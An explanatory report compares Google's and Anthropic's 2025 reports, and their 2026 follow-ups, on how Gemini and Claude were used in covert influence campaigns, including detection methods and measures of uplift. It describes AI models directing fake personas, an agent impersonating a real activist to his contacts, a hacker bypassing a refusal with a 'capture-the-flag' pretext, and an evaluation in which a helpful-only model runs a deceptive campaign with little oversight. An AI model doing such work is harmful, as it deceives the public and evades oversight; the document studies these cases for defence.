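# Google's and Anthropic's 2025 reports on the use of Gemini and Claude in influence campaigns

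## What the two reports are and what an AI company can see

An influence operation is a deceptive, coordinated effort to sway an audience while hiding who is behind it. In early 2025, Google and Anthropic each described how people had used their chatbots, Gemini and Claude, in such operations. Google published *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) on 29 January. It concluded that AI helped operators work faster and in greater volume but gave them no new capabilities. Anthropic published *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) on 23 April. In the report's main case, a commercial operator used Claude to decide what more than a hundred fake social media accounts should do. Anthropic concluded that AI had begun to run part of an operation and would make sophisticated campaigns easier to start.

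Google's report is a survey of about thirty pages by the Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG), which tracks government-backed hackers, influence operators and serious cybercriminals. According to a Google spokesperson quoted in TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*, the research took place over the course of 2024. Anthropic's report is a blog post with four case studies. Its title is dated "March 2025", but it came out in late April. The post spends only a few paragraphs on the influence case and links to a separate full report on it by Ken Lebedev, Alex Moix and Jacob Klein, which The Hacker News (2025) quoted at some length.

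OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a similar report in 2024. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* described five operations, from Russia, China, Iran and a company in Israel, that had used OpenAI's models without meaningfully enlarging their audiences. OpenAI still publishes such reports, including *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which came out on 8 October 2026.

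### The basic terms

An influence operation deceives people about who is speaking, though its content may be accurate. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes one campaign in which accounts posing as Americans complained about electricity bills and linked to genuine news stories on power prices. OpenAI judged that a social media team at a private Chinese company working for provincial governments probably ran the accounts.

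A persona is the invented identity behind a fake account, with its biography, opinions and voice. One operator can run many personas, including ones that disagree with each other. OpenAI's *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024) describes a Russian network, nicknamed Bad Grammar, whose operators generated comments for personas on both sides of American politics. Sometimes two of these personas took opposing views under the same post.

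An authentic account belongs to a real person or body and is not part of the operation. Anyone counting engagement has to count authentic accounts separately, because operators can reply to their own posts. STOIC, the Israeli company in OpenAI's 2024 report, generated short texts, posted them on Instagram and X, and then used other accounts to post replies it had also generated.

Attribution, the judgement of who ran or paid for an operation, is often partial. Anthropic found that the operator in its report promoted narratives consistent with state-affiliated campaigns, but it did not confirm a link to any state. Attribution is especially hard when the operator is a firm with clients, because identifying the people who ran the operation does not reveal who paid them.

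Google's report devotes about sixteen pages to government-backed hacking and seven to influence operations. The hackers, called "advanced persistent threats", break into computer systems to spy or destroy, while influence operators try to sway people, mostly in public. General statements about "threat actors" in Google's summary cover both groups, and the refusals it describes in most detail concern malware, phishing and the like. Anthropic's post also covers three cases of cybercrime and fraud: an attempt to break into security cameras with leaked passwords, a recruitment scam, and a novice who used Claude to write malware.

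### What an AI company sees and what it misses

An AI company sees users' prompts, the model's responses, and account data such as where the user connects from and how they registered. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Iranian operators who used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to get around a block on their country, but then repeatedly named their locations, institutions and roles in conversation with Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the Russian group in OpenAI's October 2026 report used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, which a social media platform would not normally see.

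An AI company cannot see what happens to text after an operator copies it out of the chat window. The operator may rewrite it, discard it, or post it from an account the company does not know about. OpenAI acknowledged in 2024 that it does not always know how content from its products spreads. Anthropic's 2026 report describes two cases with this problem. A man in Bangladesh used Claude to produce at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 image prompts. Claude does not generate images, so he probably took the prompts to another company's model, and Anthropic could not identify all the channels that published the results. A Turkish company selling election manipulation in Malaysia used Claude to build dashboards that tracked likes and views, one of which recorded figures in the millions for a senior official's account. Anthropic could not check those figures because they came from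 the operator's own software.

A platform such as Facebook or X can see roughly the opposite of what an AI company can. It has the posts, account creation dates, followers, likes, and records of who saw what. It usually can't see the prompts behind a comment and often can't tell whether a model or a person wrote it. Google is a partial exception among AI companies because it also owns YouTube, but for a post on X or Telegram it depends on outside evidence, as other AI companies do.

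Investigators can trace some of a model's output by searching public posts for matching text. OpenAI did this for Bad Grammar and found its comments on Telegram, where very few had received a like or a reply. Anthropic did the same in 2026 for people working with Russian state media, and the matches ranged from a Telegram post with about 2,000 views to copy that was read on air. Matching gives a minimum for how much was published, because it misses text that the operator reworded or translated and anything posted in private groups. View counts also don't show whether viewers believed what they read.

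### How each company found its cases

Google started with government-backed groups it already knew. GTIG follows these groups through technical signals, including traces of the infrastructure they use, and it compared those signals with activity on the Gemini web application. A match let GTIG connect a user to a known group, and analysts then went through the prompts with help from language models. This is a good way to establish who was using Gemini, and investigators often had a record of how the same group had worked before. But the data would not include an operator GTIG had never tracked, however inventive their use of Gemini.

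Anthropic's methods start from the conversations, and its post names three tools.

Classifiers are models that check users' requests for potential harm and assess Claude's replies, either before or after the user receives them. They work well on obviously harmful messages, but most messages in an influence operation aren't obviously harmful. For example, a request for a polite comment on energy policy looks the same whether it comes from a citizen or from someone running a hundred personas.

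Clio groups large numbers of conversations by similarity and writes a description of each group. An analyst can then notice an odd description without reading everyone's chats or knowing in advance what to search for.

In hierarchical summarization, a model summarizes each interaction and then summarizes the summaries. This can reveal a pattern spread over hundreds of exchanges even if no single exchange would worry a reader.

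With these tools Anthropic could find an operator nobody had reported before. A single well-documented case can establish that an operator used Claude to direct accounts, but not how many others do, and Anthropic published only cases it had selected. It chose them because they "clearly illustrate emerging trends", called the influence operation the most novel of them, and described all of them as representative of broader patterns, without figures to support that. In 2026 Anthropic was more careful and told readers that its published cases were not typical misuse. Google's report does contain counts of groups and shares of use, but no total number of prompts, and its shares describe only the groups GTIG was tracking.

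### Three meanings of uplift

Uplift is what an operator can do or achieve with AI beyond what they could without it. The word can mean at least three things, and much of the apparent disagreement between companies comes from writers using different meanings.

One benefit of AI to an operator is a productivity gain, which means doing a familiar task faster, more cheaply or in greater volume. Some of these tasks are mundane. OpenAI caught operators asking its models for translations and for help converting double quotation marks to single ones in lists.

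Another is a novel capability, meaning that the operator can now do something they could not do before. The capability could be new to the field or only to that operator. Google was looking for "novel or unique" techniques, which suggests techniques new to the field. The novice in Anthropic's malware case went from a simple script to a malware builder with a graphical interface and features for evading detection. Other people could already make such tools, but he apparently could not. So an investigator could find no new techniques and still miss a large change in what weak operators can do. Google acknowledged that AI helps less skilled actors to learn existing techniques and develop tools more quickly.

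The remaining meaning is a greater effect on an audience, where more real people see the content, respond to it, or change their minds. In 2024, OpenAI told readers to distinguish "between effort and effect" after finding no sign that the networks' extra volume brought more engagement from authentic audiences.

Someone can become more capable without doing more harm. A person who doubles their output of comments that nobody reads, for example, has gained in speed and scale but done about as much harm as before. Anthropic's later definition of uplift combines capability and harm. In the hacking chapter of its 2026 report, Anthropic defined uplift as the capability boost from AI, "or how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI", and proposed to judge it by speed, scale and depth.

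Each version of the claim also needs different evidence. Prompts can show fairly directly that an operator is using AI for work that people used to do. To show that AI gave the operator a new capability, an investigator has to know what the operator could do before. An effect on an audience would be visible, if anywhere, on the platforms. Every version requires comparing the operation with the same operation run without AI, which nobody can observe.

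### The Breakout Scale

The usual measure of an influence operation's effect on an audience is the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator of such operations, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. Outside researchers rarely know what an operation is trying to achieve, so they can't easily measure its success. *The Breakout Scale* proposed sorting operations into six categories by how far their content spreads beyond the place where the operator planted it, which researchers can observe from the moment of posting.

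| Category | Where the content has spread |
|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Beyond social media, into mainstream media |
| Five | To high-profile people, such as celebrities or political candidates, who amplify it |
| Six | To a policy response or other concrete action; a call for violence also puts an operation here |

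In May 2024 OpenAI put none of the five operations it reported above Category Two. It put Bad Grammar, which posted only on Telegram, in Category One. Google's January 2025 report does not use the scale.

The ratings involve some judgement. In 2026 Anthropic placed the Bangladeshi fake-news operation in Category Three because matching videos had appeared on several channels and platforms, though it reported no evidence that the content had reached an audience beyond those accounts. Nimmo's definition requires several communities as well as several platforms, so Category Three seems high. Anthropic also complained in its full 2025 report that the scale suits operations that want to go viral and fits poorly with those that try to build relationships slowly. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* develops this complaint.

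A high rating is not evidence of uplift, either. The Russian operation in OpenAI's October 2026 report reached Category Five, the first that OpenAI had disrupted at that level, as Bot Mutiny reported. The group used ChatGPT mainly for reports to a superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see it using the models to create campaign content. Its material spread widely, but the rating does not show how much ChatGPT contributed to that.

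## Google's conclusion: faster work, no new capabilities

Google identified fifteen influence groups using Gemini: eight linked to Iran, four to Russia and three to China. They used it for research, writing and translation, and for advice on how to reach more people. Google concluded that Gemini sped up their work but gave them no new capabilities, largely because most of their requests would look normal coming from a small news site or a marketing agency.

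### What the operators asked for

Iranian groups sent three quarters of the prompts that Google linked to influence operators. Many of their requests involved existing text, which fits their older habit of mixing original and borrowed material. They translated news-like articles and then had Gemini explain particular phrases in context. They asked it to make text sound like a native English speaker wrote it, and to rewrite passages about immigration and crime in a particular style or tone. To attract an audience, they also asked for search-optimized articles, a French headline that would get viewers to engage, and catchy or urgent video titles and hashtags in English and Farsi.

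A few Iranian requests were closer to propaganda, though an opinion columnist might make any of them too. Operators asked for a report critical of Bahrain, text attacking a government minister, and a description of how a popular American TV show perpetuates harmful stereotypes.

DRAGONBRIDGE, a pro-China network that Google calls the most prolific influence operator it tracks, accounts for about three quarters of the Chinese groups' activity. It mostly used Gemini to look things up, and only in a handful of cases to write articles. Google's examples for the Chinese groups include research on Taiwanese politicians and their actions toward China, a comparison of social media platforms' features, and a summary of a trailer for a film about a Chinese dissident.

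Half of the Russian activity came from an operator that Google calls KRYMSKYBRIDGE and links to a Russian consulting firm that works with the government. About 40% came from people associated with organizations that the late oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin used to control. Some of the Russian requests resembled office work at a communications firm, such as drafting a proposal for a social media agency, rewriting article titles to get more attention, and brainstorming a PR campaign with matching visual designs.

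The Russian operators also researched tools for building chatbots, developer tools for working with language models, and ways to analyse text. Google thought they might be interested in building AI systems on infrastructure they control. If they succeeded, they could stop using Gemini, and Google would then see less of their work.

Google's summary lists "developing personas" among the uses of Gemini but gives few examples of it. The only item under persona creation is a logo for Iran and a profile of a media company for China, and the Russian list has no such item. None of the examples shows an operator using Gemini to invent a fake person with a biography and opinions, though Google did not present them as a full record.

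### What the shares cannot show

Google gave no total, so Iran's three-quarters share could be hundreds of prompts or hundreds of thousands. The number of prompts is also a poor measure of work, because many requests for single synonyms can produce less than one request for a whole article.

Google's figures show that the number of prompts a group sends can be a poor measure of its output. If Iranian groups sent three quarters of the prompts, the Chinese and Russian groups together sent about a quarter. DRAGONBRIDGE accounted for about three quarters of the Chinese activity, so it sent at most about a fifth of all prompts (assuming Google measured activity in prompts throughout). Yet it is the most prolific operator on Google's list. It evidently produced most of its content without Gemini, so a ranking by Gemini use would understate its output.

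The shares don't measure reach either. Google did not report whether these groups published the text they made with Gemini, or how many people saw it.

In its chapter on hacking, Google's report also offers some guesses about why three Russian government-backed hacking groups used Gemini so little. The hackers might be avoiding Western platforms to escape monitoring, using Russian or locally hosted models, or preferring another Western company's model. Google did not apply these guesses to influence operators, although the last one could apply to them, since OpenAI has repeatedly caught Russian influence operators using ChatGPT.

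The finding of low use by hackers may also be out of date. SC Media's *Russian influence operations shift focus to US and Europe, leveraging AI* (2026), a short summary of The Register's reporting on Google's research, reports that Russian hacking groups now use ChatGPT and Gemini extensively. Although the headline refers to influence operations, the uses the article lists are malware development, infrastructure and lures for attacks.

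### The argument for "not yet the game-changer"

Google wrote that AI "is not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be". It made this judgement about hackers and influence operators together, for roughly these reasons:

1. Both kinds of user mostly gave Gemini common tasks, such as research, troubleshooting code, and creating or translating content.
2. Analysts looked for new techniques that depended on AI and found none.
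3. Attempts to get around Gemini's safety controls were basic, and they failed.
4. Gemini helped with ordinary tasks but refused more elaborate or plainly malicious ones.

Google compared language models to Metasploit and Cobalt Strike, toolkits that give skilled hackers a ready-made framework for attacks. It limited its conclusion to "current" models "on their own", and expected hackers and influence operators to change their methods as new models appeared, along with agentic systems, which can carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

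The two points about safety controls have little bearing on influence operations. Google saw only a handful of jailbreak attempts, in which users try to make a model ignore its restrictions, and all of its examples involve hacking. Users copied prompts that were already public and added their own requests, such as one for basic instructions for making ransomware. One hacking group asked for a program to flood a website with traffic and abandoned the session when Gemini refused. Of the refused requests that Google describes, the one for a way around the checks on creating Google accounts would have been the most useful to an influence operator, because fake personas need accounts. Google did not identify who made that request.

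The influence chapter records no refusals. This is unsurprising, since translating or retitling an article looks innocent, and a model that refused to do it would be useless to journalists. Gemini's safeguards may well have stopped some hackers from getting what they wanted, but there is no sign that they hindered the influence operators much, so the operators' lack of new capabilities needs another explanation.

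The safeguards soon looked weaker even for hacking. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes a China-linked hacker who asked Gemini to find vulnerabilities on a compromised system and got a refusal. When the hacker then claimed to be taking part in a "capture-the-flag" contest, a legitimate security competition, Gemini gave information that could help with a real attack. The hacker later used the same pretext for other work.

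For influence operations, Google's argument that Gemini added no new capabilities depends on the tasks being ordinary. This is decent evidence, because propagandists translated articles and wrote headlines long before chatbots existed, and GTIG had tracked some of these groups for years. If Gemini had let them do something new to the field, GTIG would have had a good chance of noticing it when reviewing their prompts.

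Google's report is weaker evidence about what was new to each group. Suppose an Iranian team with no fluent French speaker can now publish headlines that French readers find natural. French speakers could already write such headlines, but this team has gained access to an audience. Google did not report which languages the groups could already write well, so a reader can't tell whether Gemini saved them translation time or let them write well in languages they couldn't before.

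Google did not measure the productivity gain either, and gave no figures for hours saved or for articles published before and after the operators adopted Gemini. The operators probably gained something, because people seldom keep using a tool that slows them down, but the gain could be anywhere from trivial to very large.

### The evidence on audiences

The influence chapter's only finding about audiences concerns AI tools other than Gemini. In 2022, DRAGONBRIDGE used a commercial service to make YouTube videos with AI-generated news presenters, and in March 2023, according to an earlier Google article, it used AI-generated images to portray American leaders negatively. The group kept making AI videos through 2024. Google found that neither the videos nor the images brought significantly higher engagement from real viewers.

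As YouTube's owner, Google could see the viewing data for those videos. But it gave no engagement figures, and it closed the channels as soon as it discovered them, which may have kept audiences small. The result is a good reason to doubt that AI video automatically attracts viewers, but we can infer little from it about the text that Iranian groups were polishing with Gemini, because a well-translated article is very different from a clumsy synthetic newsreader.

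There is also one example of AI-written text in circulation. CopyCop, a pro-Russian operation, runs websites that pose as American and European news outlets. Google thought it likely that CopyCop had used language models in 2024, because metadata in some of its stories showed that someone had prompted a model to rewrite genuine news articles with a particular political slant. Google did not connect the stories to Gemini or report how many people read them.

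Google looked for new capabilities and found none, but apart from the DRAGONBRIDGE videos and images, it reported almost nothing about effects. Some readers still took the report as a finding about effects. A week after it came out, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, published a policy brief on it titled *America's Adversaries Use AI for Malign Influence, But Not to Great Effect* (2025). That title goes further than Google's evidence.

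### Google's later updates

GTIG has since published a series of updates called *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. In them, Google revised its view of hacking within a year but hardly changed its view of influence operations.

In its update of 5 November 2025, Google said that adversaries were no longer using AI only for productivity gains. It cited malware that queries a language model while running. For example, the Russian hacking group APT28 had attacked Ukrainian targets with a program that used a model to generate commands for stealing documents. Sandra Joyce, vice-president of Google Threat Intelligence, called this a new phase and recalled that the January report had found "mostly" productivity gains.

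The same update covers influence operations only briefly. Operators were still using Gemini for research, content creation and translation. Some also asked for help with tools to automate parts of their work. The January report had already described operators researching how to automate distribution. Google had no evidence that the new tools worked and had not found the articles operators had created in public. It concluded that none of these attempts had created "breakthrough capabilities".

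Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of 12 February 2026 repeats most of this. Google again reported productivity gains but no successful automation. It added that people in China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia were producing political satire and propaganda, some of it for printed posters. Google again had not seen the generated content in use, so it presumably learned about the posters from the prompts.

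Google had more success tracing hackers' work. The February update describes a group that used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards sent phishing messages to all of those accounts. An email address is easy to match because it stays the same from prompt to attack, but operators can reword an article, and a poster may never appear online. So Google's failure to find influence content in use is weak evidence that operators didn't use it.

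In January 2025, Google looked for "novel" capabilities. In its February summary, it said that neither hackers nor influence operators had achieved breakthroughs that "fundamentally alter the threat landscape". This is a much stricter standard, and an operator could gain several useful new abilities without meeting it. Google had not dropped the older claim, though, because in the body of the update it still described the influence activity as productivity gains "rather than novel capabilities".

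Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of 11 May 2026 is the first to report advances in influence operations. Operators appeared more successful at building tools to support their work, and more of them were using AI-generated narration on contentious political topics. Google repeated that it had found no breakthrough and had not seen the Gemini-made content in use, but it did not repeat its earlier statement that it had seen no successful automation.

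The May update also covers Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that GTIG was tracking on the open internet. The campaign had long made fake videos carrying the branding of media companies and other well-known organizations. This time, its operators took a real news video, attached a montage with a false message, and added a voice so similar to the original journalist's that Google suspected AI voice cloning. Google did not name the tool.

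Google classed this as an improvement to an established tactic. That description fits the campaign, which was already borrowing the credibility of news organizations. But faking a particular journalist's voice is hard without AI or a good impressionist, so it may well be a new capability for this operator, though not a breakthrough for the field. Google gave no figures on how many people saw or believed the videos.

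The executive summary of the May update makes a stronger claim than the section it summarizes. Google wrote in the summary that AI tools help with "the fabrication of digital consensus" by producing synthetic media "at scale", and gave Operation Overload as the example. But the section describes a few impersonated journalists and gives no count of videos or accounts. A fake consensus would need many apparently independent voices agreeing, and the section has no example of that.

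By autumn the gap between hacking and influence operations had widened. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of 8 September 2026 is subtitled "From Prompting to Autonomy", and the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of 16 November 2026 opens with attackers deploying autonomous systems of several AI agents. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) recounts a case from the September update in which attackers went from breaking into a cloud account to harvesting credentials on a mass scale in less than six hours. An AI coding chatbot handled most of the steps. John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, told ITPro that one could now assume all threat actors were using AI and had benefited from it.

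On influence operations, the September update was much closer to the January 2025 report. Mitchell reports that Google had still seen no major leap, only better productivity in translation, content creation and persona building. The persona work was more concrete than the logo in the January report. Iranian operators had AI write prompts for image generators, which they used to build false personas. Google had also not seen anyone successfully deploy interactive AI bots in a live influence campaign. This doesn't rule out failed attempts, or a less ambitious arrangement in which a model chooses what an account should do and a person or a simple script carries it out.

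## Anthropic's conclusion: Claude directed the fake accounts

Anthropic had described an arrangement of this kind in April 2025, in which Claude decided whether each of a commercial operator's fake accounts on X and Facebook should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. Anthropic did not measure how much Claude had helped. It predicted that such operations would spread and become easier to start, but its cases from 2026 support only part of that forecast.

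### How the operation worked

The operator had clients in several countries, all outside the United States. The Hacker News reported that Anthropic's researchers had identified at least four campaigns. The accounts promoted the United Arab Emirates as a place to do business and criticized European regulation. They pushed messages about energy security to Europeans and about cultural identity to Iranians. They also supported Albanian figures, Kenyan politicians and development projects in Kenya. The accounts expressed moderate opinions, and the operator cared more about keeping them active than about going viral. Anthropic did not confirm that any state was involved.

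Each persona had a structured record of its attributes, past interactions and political themes, which software could read and update. Language models don't automatically remember earlier conversations, so without this record a persona could easily contradict itself from one day to the next, or between X and Facebook.

To see how the steps fit together, suppose a real bakery owner in Rotterdam complains on X that new packaging rules have given her two weeks of paperwork, and one of the operator's clients wants the UAE to look attractive to businesses.

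1. Claude receives the post and the record of a persona, say a Dutch logistics manager called Pieter who likes the EU but is impatient with its bureaucracy.
2. Claude decides that Pieter should comment. For a persona in the Kenyan campaign, it would probably decide to ignore the post.
3. Claude writes the comment in Dutch and in Pieter's voice. Pieter sympathizes with the baker and mentions a former colleague who registered a company in Dubai within days. If a picture would work better, Claude writes a prompt for an image generator and later evaluates the image.
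4. Pieter's account posts the comment. His record now includes it, so he can mention the same colleague next month.

Claude only produced text, so the operator's software or staff must have carried out the likes and shares. The operator also set some general rules, such as responding with humor and sarcasm when someone accused the accounts of being bots.

Anthropic called this use of Claude "especially novel". Anyone who runs fake accounts by hand has to make the same decisions. But reading posts in several languages for a hundred personas with different opinions takes a lot of staff, and a simple script that likes every post with a certain hashtag is a poor substitute. Claude probably saved the operator a good deal of labor. It may also have given them a new capability, if they could not have hired people to do the same work, but Anthropic did not report how they had worked before.

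### What "tens of thousands" means

Anthropic reported that the operation had engaged with tens of thousands of authentic accounts. This figure covers the accounts that the bots approached, whether or not anyone responded. For example, if a bot likes a baker's post, she is counted whether she never notices the like or replies that the account is obviously a bot.

Reaching such a total doesn't take much activity. If a hundred fake accounts each approach two new people a day, they reach 20,000 people in a hundred days. Anthropic gave no figures for replies, followers or views, and had no evidence about whether anyone changed their mind.

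None of the content went viral, which would be a sign of failure for most operations. This operator was trying to build relationships slowly, which is why Anthropic asked for new ways to measure impact. A persona that fifty people in a local Facebook group trust could matter without a single popular post. But readers can't tell from the figures Anthropic published whether the operation was slowly earning trust or nearly everyone ignored it.

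### What Anthropic concluded about uplift

Anthropic concluded that people were starting to use advanced models to "semi-autonomously orchestrate complex abuse systems" involving many social media bots, and it expected this to continue as AI agents improved. It also concluded that AI could let people do work that previously required more technical skill than they had. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic warned in the full report that similar operations could become common in the coming years as AI made them even easier to run.

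The claim that Claude directed the fake accounts is well supported for this one operator, because Anthropic could read the conversations in which Claude made the decisions. The evidence about less skilled people comes from a different case in the post, that of the novice who wrote malware and whose other tools grew from basic functions to facial recognition and dark web scanning. Anthropic had not confirmed that the novice used the malware on anyone.

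Anthropic called the operation "professional", and whoever ran it could manage a hundred personas for several clients through custom software. The case is therefore evidence that AI can help a capable firm, but not that a beginner can now run a campaign. A beginner with money could hire the firm, but people could hire such firms before chatbots existed.

Anthropic did not test either claim by comparing the operator's work with and without Claude. It published no figures for staff, costs or the number of accounts the operator had managed earlier. "Lowering the barrier" was a reasonable prediction from what the model could do, but it needed testing against later cases.

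### The nine cases of September 2026

Anthropic published those cases on 10 September 2026, in a much longer report on misuse it had disrupted since December 2025. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) highlighted the surveillance findings, but the report also has a chapter on nine influence operations. The people behind them included government officials, state media staff, commercial firms, local political operators and an exiled opposition movement. They used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no influence operations using its more powerful Fable or Mythos models.

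Anthropic's chapter on hacking gives some concrete figures for speed and scale, two of its three measures of uplift. For example, break-ins took two to three hours, and single operators handled dozens of victims at once. For influence operations, Anthropic mostly estimated how much staff Claude had replaced. It judged, for example, that Iranian propagandists would otherwise have needed "a fully staffed program office" to produce their plans and manuals. This is plausible, but it rests only on the investigators' judgment.

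In the hacking chapter, Anthropic wrote that autonomy and harm are separate, and that a human had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins. By the same reasoning, an influence operation in which Claude makes more of the decisions is not necessarily more persuasive.

### LKM Company: 8,913 articles and few readers

The best figures on volume come from the case of LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. In mid-2025 it set up about 70 websites that posed as independent local newsrooms, registering their domains within ten weeks. The sites had invented journalists, and each had a matching account on X. More than 250 other fake X accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, spread the articles and commented on them.

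Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real reporting. It returned each article in a fixed format so LKM could publish it automatically. LKM sometimes had it rewrite the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, or add a political angle to a story that had none. It also moved stories to unrelated countries without their original context. By Anthropic's count, the network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages.

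The network concentrated on the United States, Brazil, France and the Democratic Republic of Congo and had no consistent politics. On 11 September 2025, several sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, each adjusting the tone for its audience. Anthropic suspected that one or more customers had a stake in that conflict, but it could not identify them and found no evidence that a government was directing the work. It also described a "heavy focus" on Congo, with 318 articles that mostly supported the Congolese government, though these made up less than 4% of the network's output.

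Using AI must have greatly increased LKM's output. A writer who rewrote ten articles a day would need almost 900 working days to produce 8,913 articles, and LKM would have needed writers in twenty languages.

Most of the articles drew little observable engagement, and Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale because the content did not spread beyond LKM's own sites and accounts. Anthropic wrote that it had disrupted the operation early, before LKM could build an authentic audience. But the sites dated from mid-2025, and the report covers disruptions from December 2025 onward, so LKM probably had several months to find readers.

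### Whether the forecast came true

Anthropic does not describe Claude choosing, post by post, what each account should do in any of the nine cases. Claude usually wrote content or helped to build related tools and documents. In Kenya, for example, one person had it produce batches of exactly 50 tweets, many praising a minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. That person had decided on the political message beforehand, and used the same method to advertise retail brands.

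The nearest successor to the 2025 operation is a campaign that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an exiled opposition group. Its members shared an AI agent, built on Claude, that kept long-term memory files and could keep producing content without a person directing each session. They had the agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, then pose as him in live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knew, the contacts did not realize that AI was involved. This goes further than choosing when to comment, because the agent had to maintain relationships with people who already knew the activist. It also closely resembles the interactive bots that Google, two days earlier, had reported never seeing anyone deploy successfully. People still had a large role, and a committee approved content.

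The Turkish company selling election manipulation in Malaysia instead used Claude to build and run a platform with about a thousand fake accounts on X. The platform combined census and electoral data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies so clients could target voters by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. Users could also set how many artificial views a target should receive, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. This is another reason to distrust the millions of views on the company's dashboards, since its own fake accounts may have generated them.

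The prediction about a lower barrier has better support now than it did in 2025. The man in Bangladesh ran his fake-news operation alone, with a program that requested stories from Claude in fixed batches and a script that scheduled videos on YouTube. One person also ran the Kenyan operation, and neither operator seems to have needed a team of writers. But the man in Bangladesh was at least comfortable with automated software, and Anthropic did not report what either operator could do before. Several of the other operators were government bodies or established companies, which already had staff and money.

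The rise from one influence case to nine does not measure how far these methods have spread, because Anthropic chooses which cases to publish. The 2026 report also covers about nine months, more people use Claude than in early 2025, and Anthropic has had more time to improve its detection. It learned of the Kenyan operation from OpenAI and of another, in the Central African Republic, from outside researchers.

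Anthropic has also tested what its models could do if an operator handed over a whole campaign. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes a simulation in which a model opens accounts, posts, tracks the results and keeps a campaign running for several weeks while the simulated platforms ban some of its accounts. In one scenario the model tries to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it tries to inflame divisions within a country. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of the model, which had less training against harmful requests, because the normal version refuses these tasks.

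At the highest difficulty, the model's median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, compared with 23.5 and 26 for Claude Opus 5. The new scores were in the range for Anthropic's Tier 2, which describes a model that can run a deceptive operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, build trust with its targets and change their beliefs over the long term. Anthropic nevertheless called the result inconclusive. The scores were close to the test's maximum, and Claude had played the targets. The model can apparently manage the accounts, post and handle setbacks, but nobody has shown that real people would believe it.

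### How far the operations reached

Anthropic gave Breakout ratings to eight of its nine influence cases. These are the ones other than LKM:

| Operation | Category | Where the content appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-government tweets in Kenya | One | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |
| Turkish company's platform for Malaysia | Two | Several platforms, with no sign of spread to authentic communities |
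| Campaign linked to the MEK | Two | The group's own media and supporting accounts |
| Three Iranian state propaganda bodies | Three | Eitaa, an Iranian messaging platform, and other platforms |
| Fake news in Bangladesh | Three | Channels and accounts on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok |
| UAE campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Three | Several social media platforms |
| Russian operation in the Central African Republic | Four | Daily radio, Telegram and local news outlets |
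| Russian state media staff | Not rated | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT |

Malaysia's rating of Two is another reason to think that Bangladesh's Three is too high, since Anthropic had roughly the same evidence about both.

The operator of the UAE campaign used Claude to write testimony about the war in Sudan for two people to give at the UN Human Rights Council as if they were independent witnesses. The campaign's rating depends on whether diplomats heard that testimony, which Anthropic left unclear. In its overview of trends, Anthropic wrote that it had observed such testimony in a live session of the Council, but in its description of the case, it wrote that it could not confirm whether any of the testimony had reached its intended audience. If diplomats did hear it, a count of social media platforms would miss the most important part of the campaign.

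Anthropic found that most of the content drew little or no authentic engagement. It stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so some of them might have done better with more time. The material reached its widest authentic audience where state media distributed it through FM, satellite and shortwave radio and global television.

In the Central African Republic, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the capital, with talking points that favored Russia and attacked France. Claude also drafted staff contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and recommended which employees to keep or fire. It refused to name real people as militants in material meant to provoke the security forces to act, so the operator attributed claims to anonymous sources instead. According to All Eyes on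 Wagner, a research project Anthropic cited, the Russian mercenary company Wagner founded and funded the station in 2017. Claude may have made the station's broadcasts cheaper to produce, but the station had been on the air for years before Claude was released.

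## Why the conclusions differ and what outside evidence shows

Google and Anthropic reached different conclusions partly because they studied different kinds of operators and partly because they meant different things by "uplift". Outside researchers have since measured some of what neither company could see. They found that AI greatly increases output, but most of the operations they studied still had few real readers or viewers.

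### Two samples that measure different things

Google looked for state-linked groups it already tracked. Anthropic looked for misuse in Claude conversations, and in April 2025 it published one influence case, chosen for its novelty. Neither sample shows how common misuse is, because neither company published the number of influence operators or their share of all conversations.

The samples don't allow a comparison of the two models, either. Anthropic caught an operator using Claude to direct fake accounts and Google caught nobody doing this with Gemini, but that doesn't mean Claude is better at it or easier to misuse. A fair comparison would require giving both models the same tasks. Operators also move between companies' products. Anthropic found the Kenyan operator described in its 2026 report after OpenAI warned it about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform.

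Google's sample would probably also have missed an operation like the one Anthropic found, even if it had run on Gemini. Google's report covers the Gemini web application, where people type into a chat window, as Data Privacy + Security Insider (2025) noted. The operator in Anthropic's case ran its personas through a "programmatic framework", according to Anthropic's researchers, quoted in The Hacker News. Software that uses a model to make decisions about hundreds of posts normally connects to the model directly, without a chat window.

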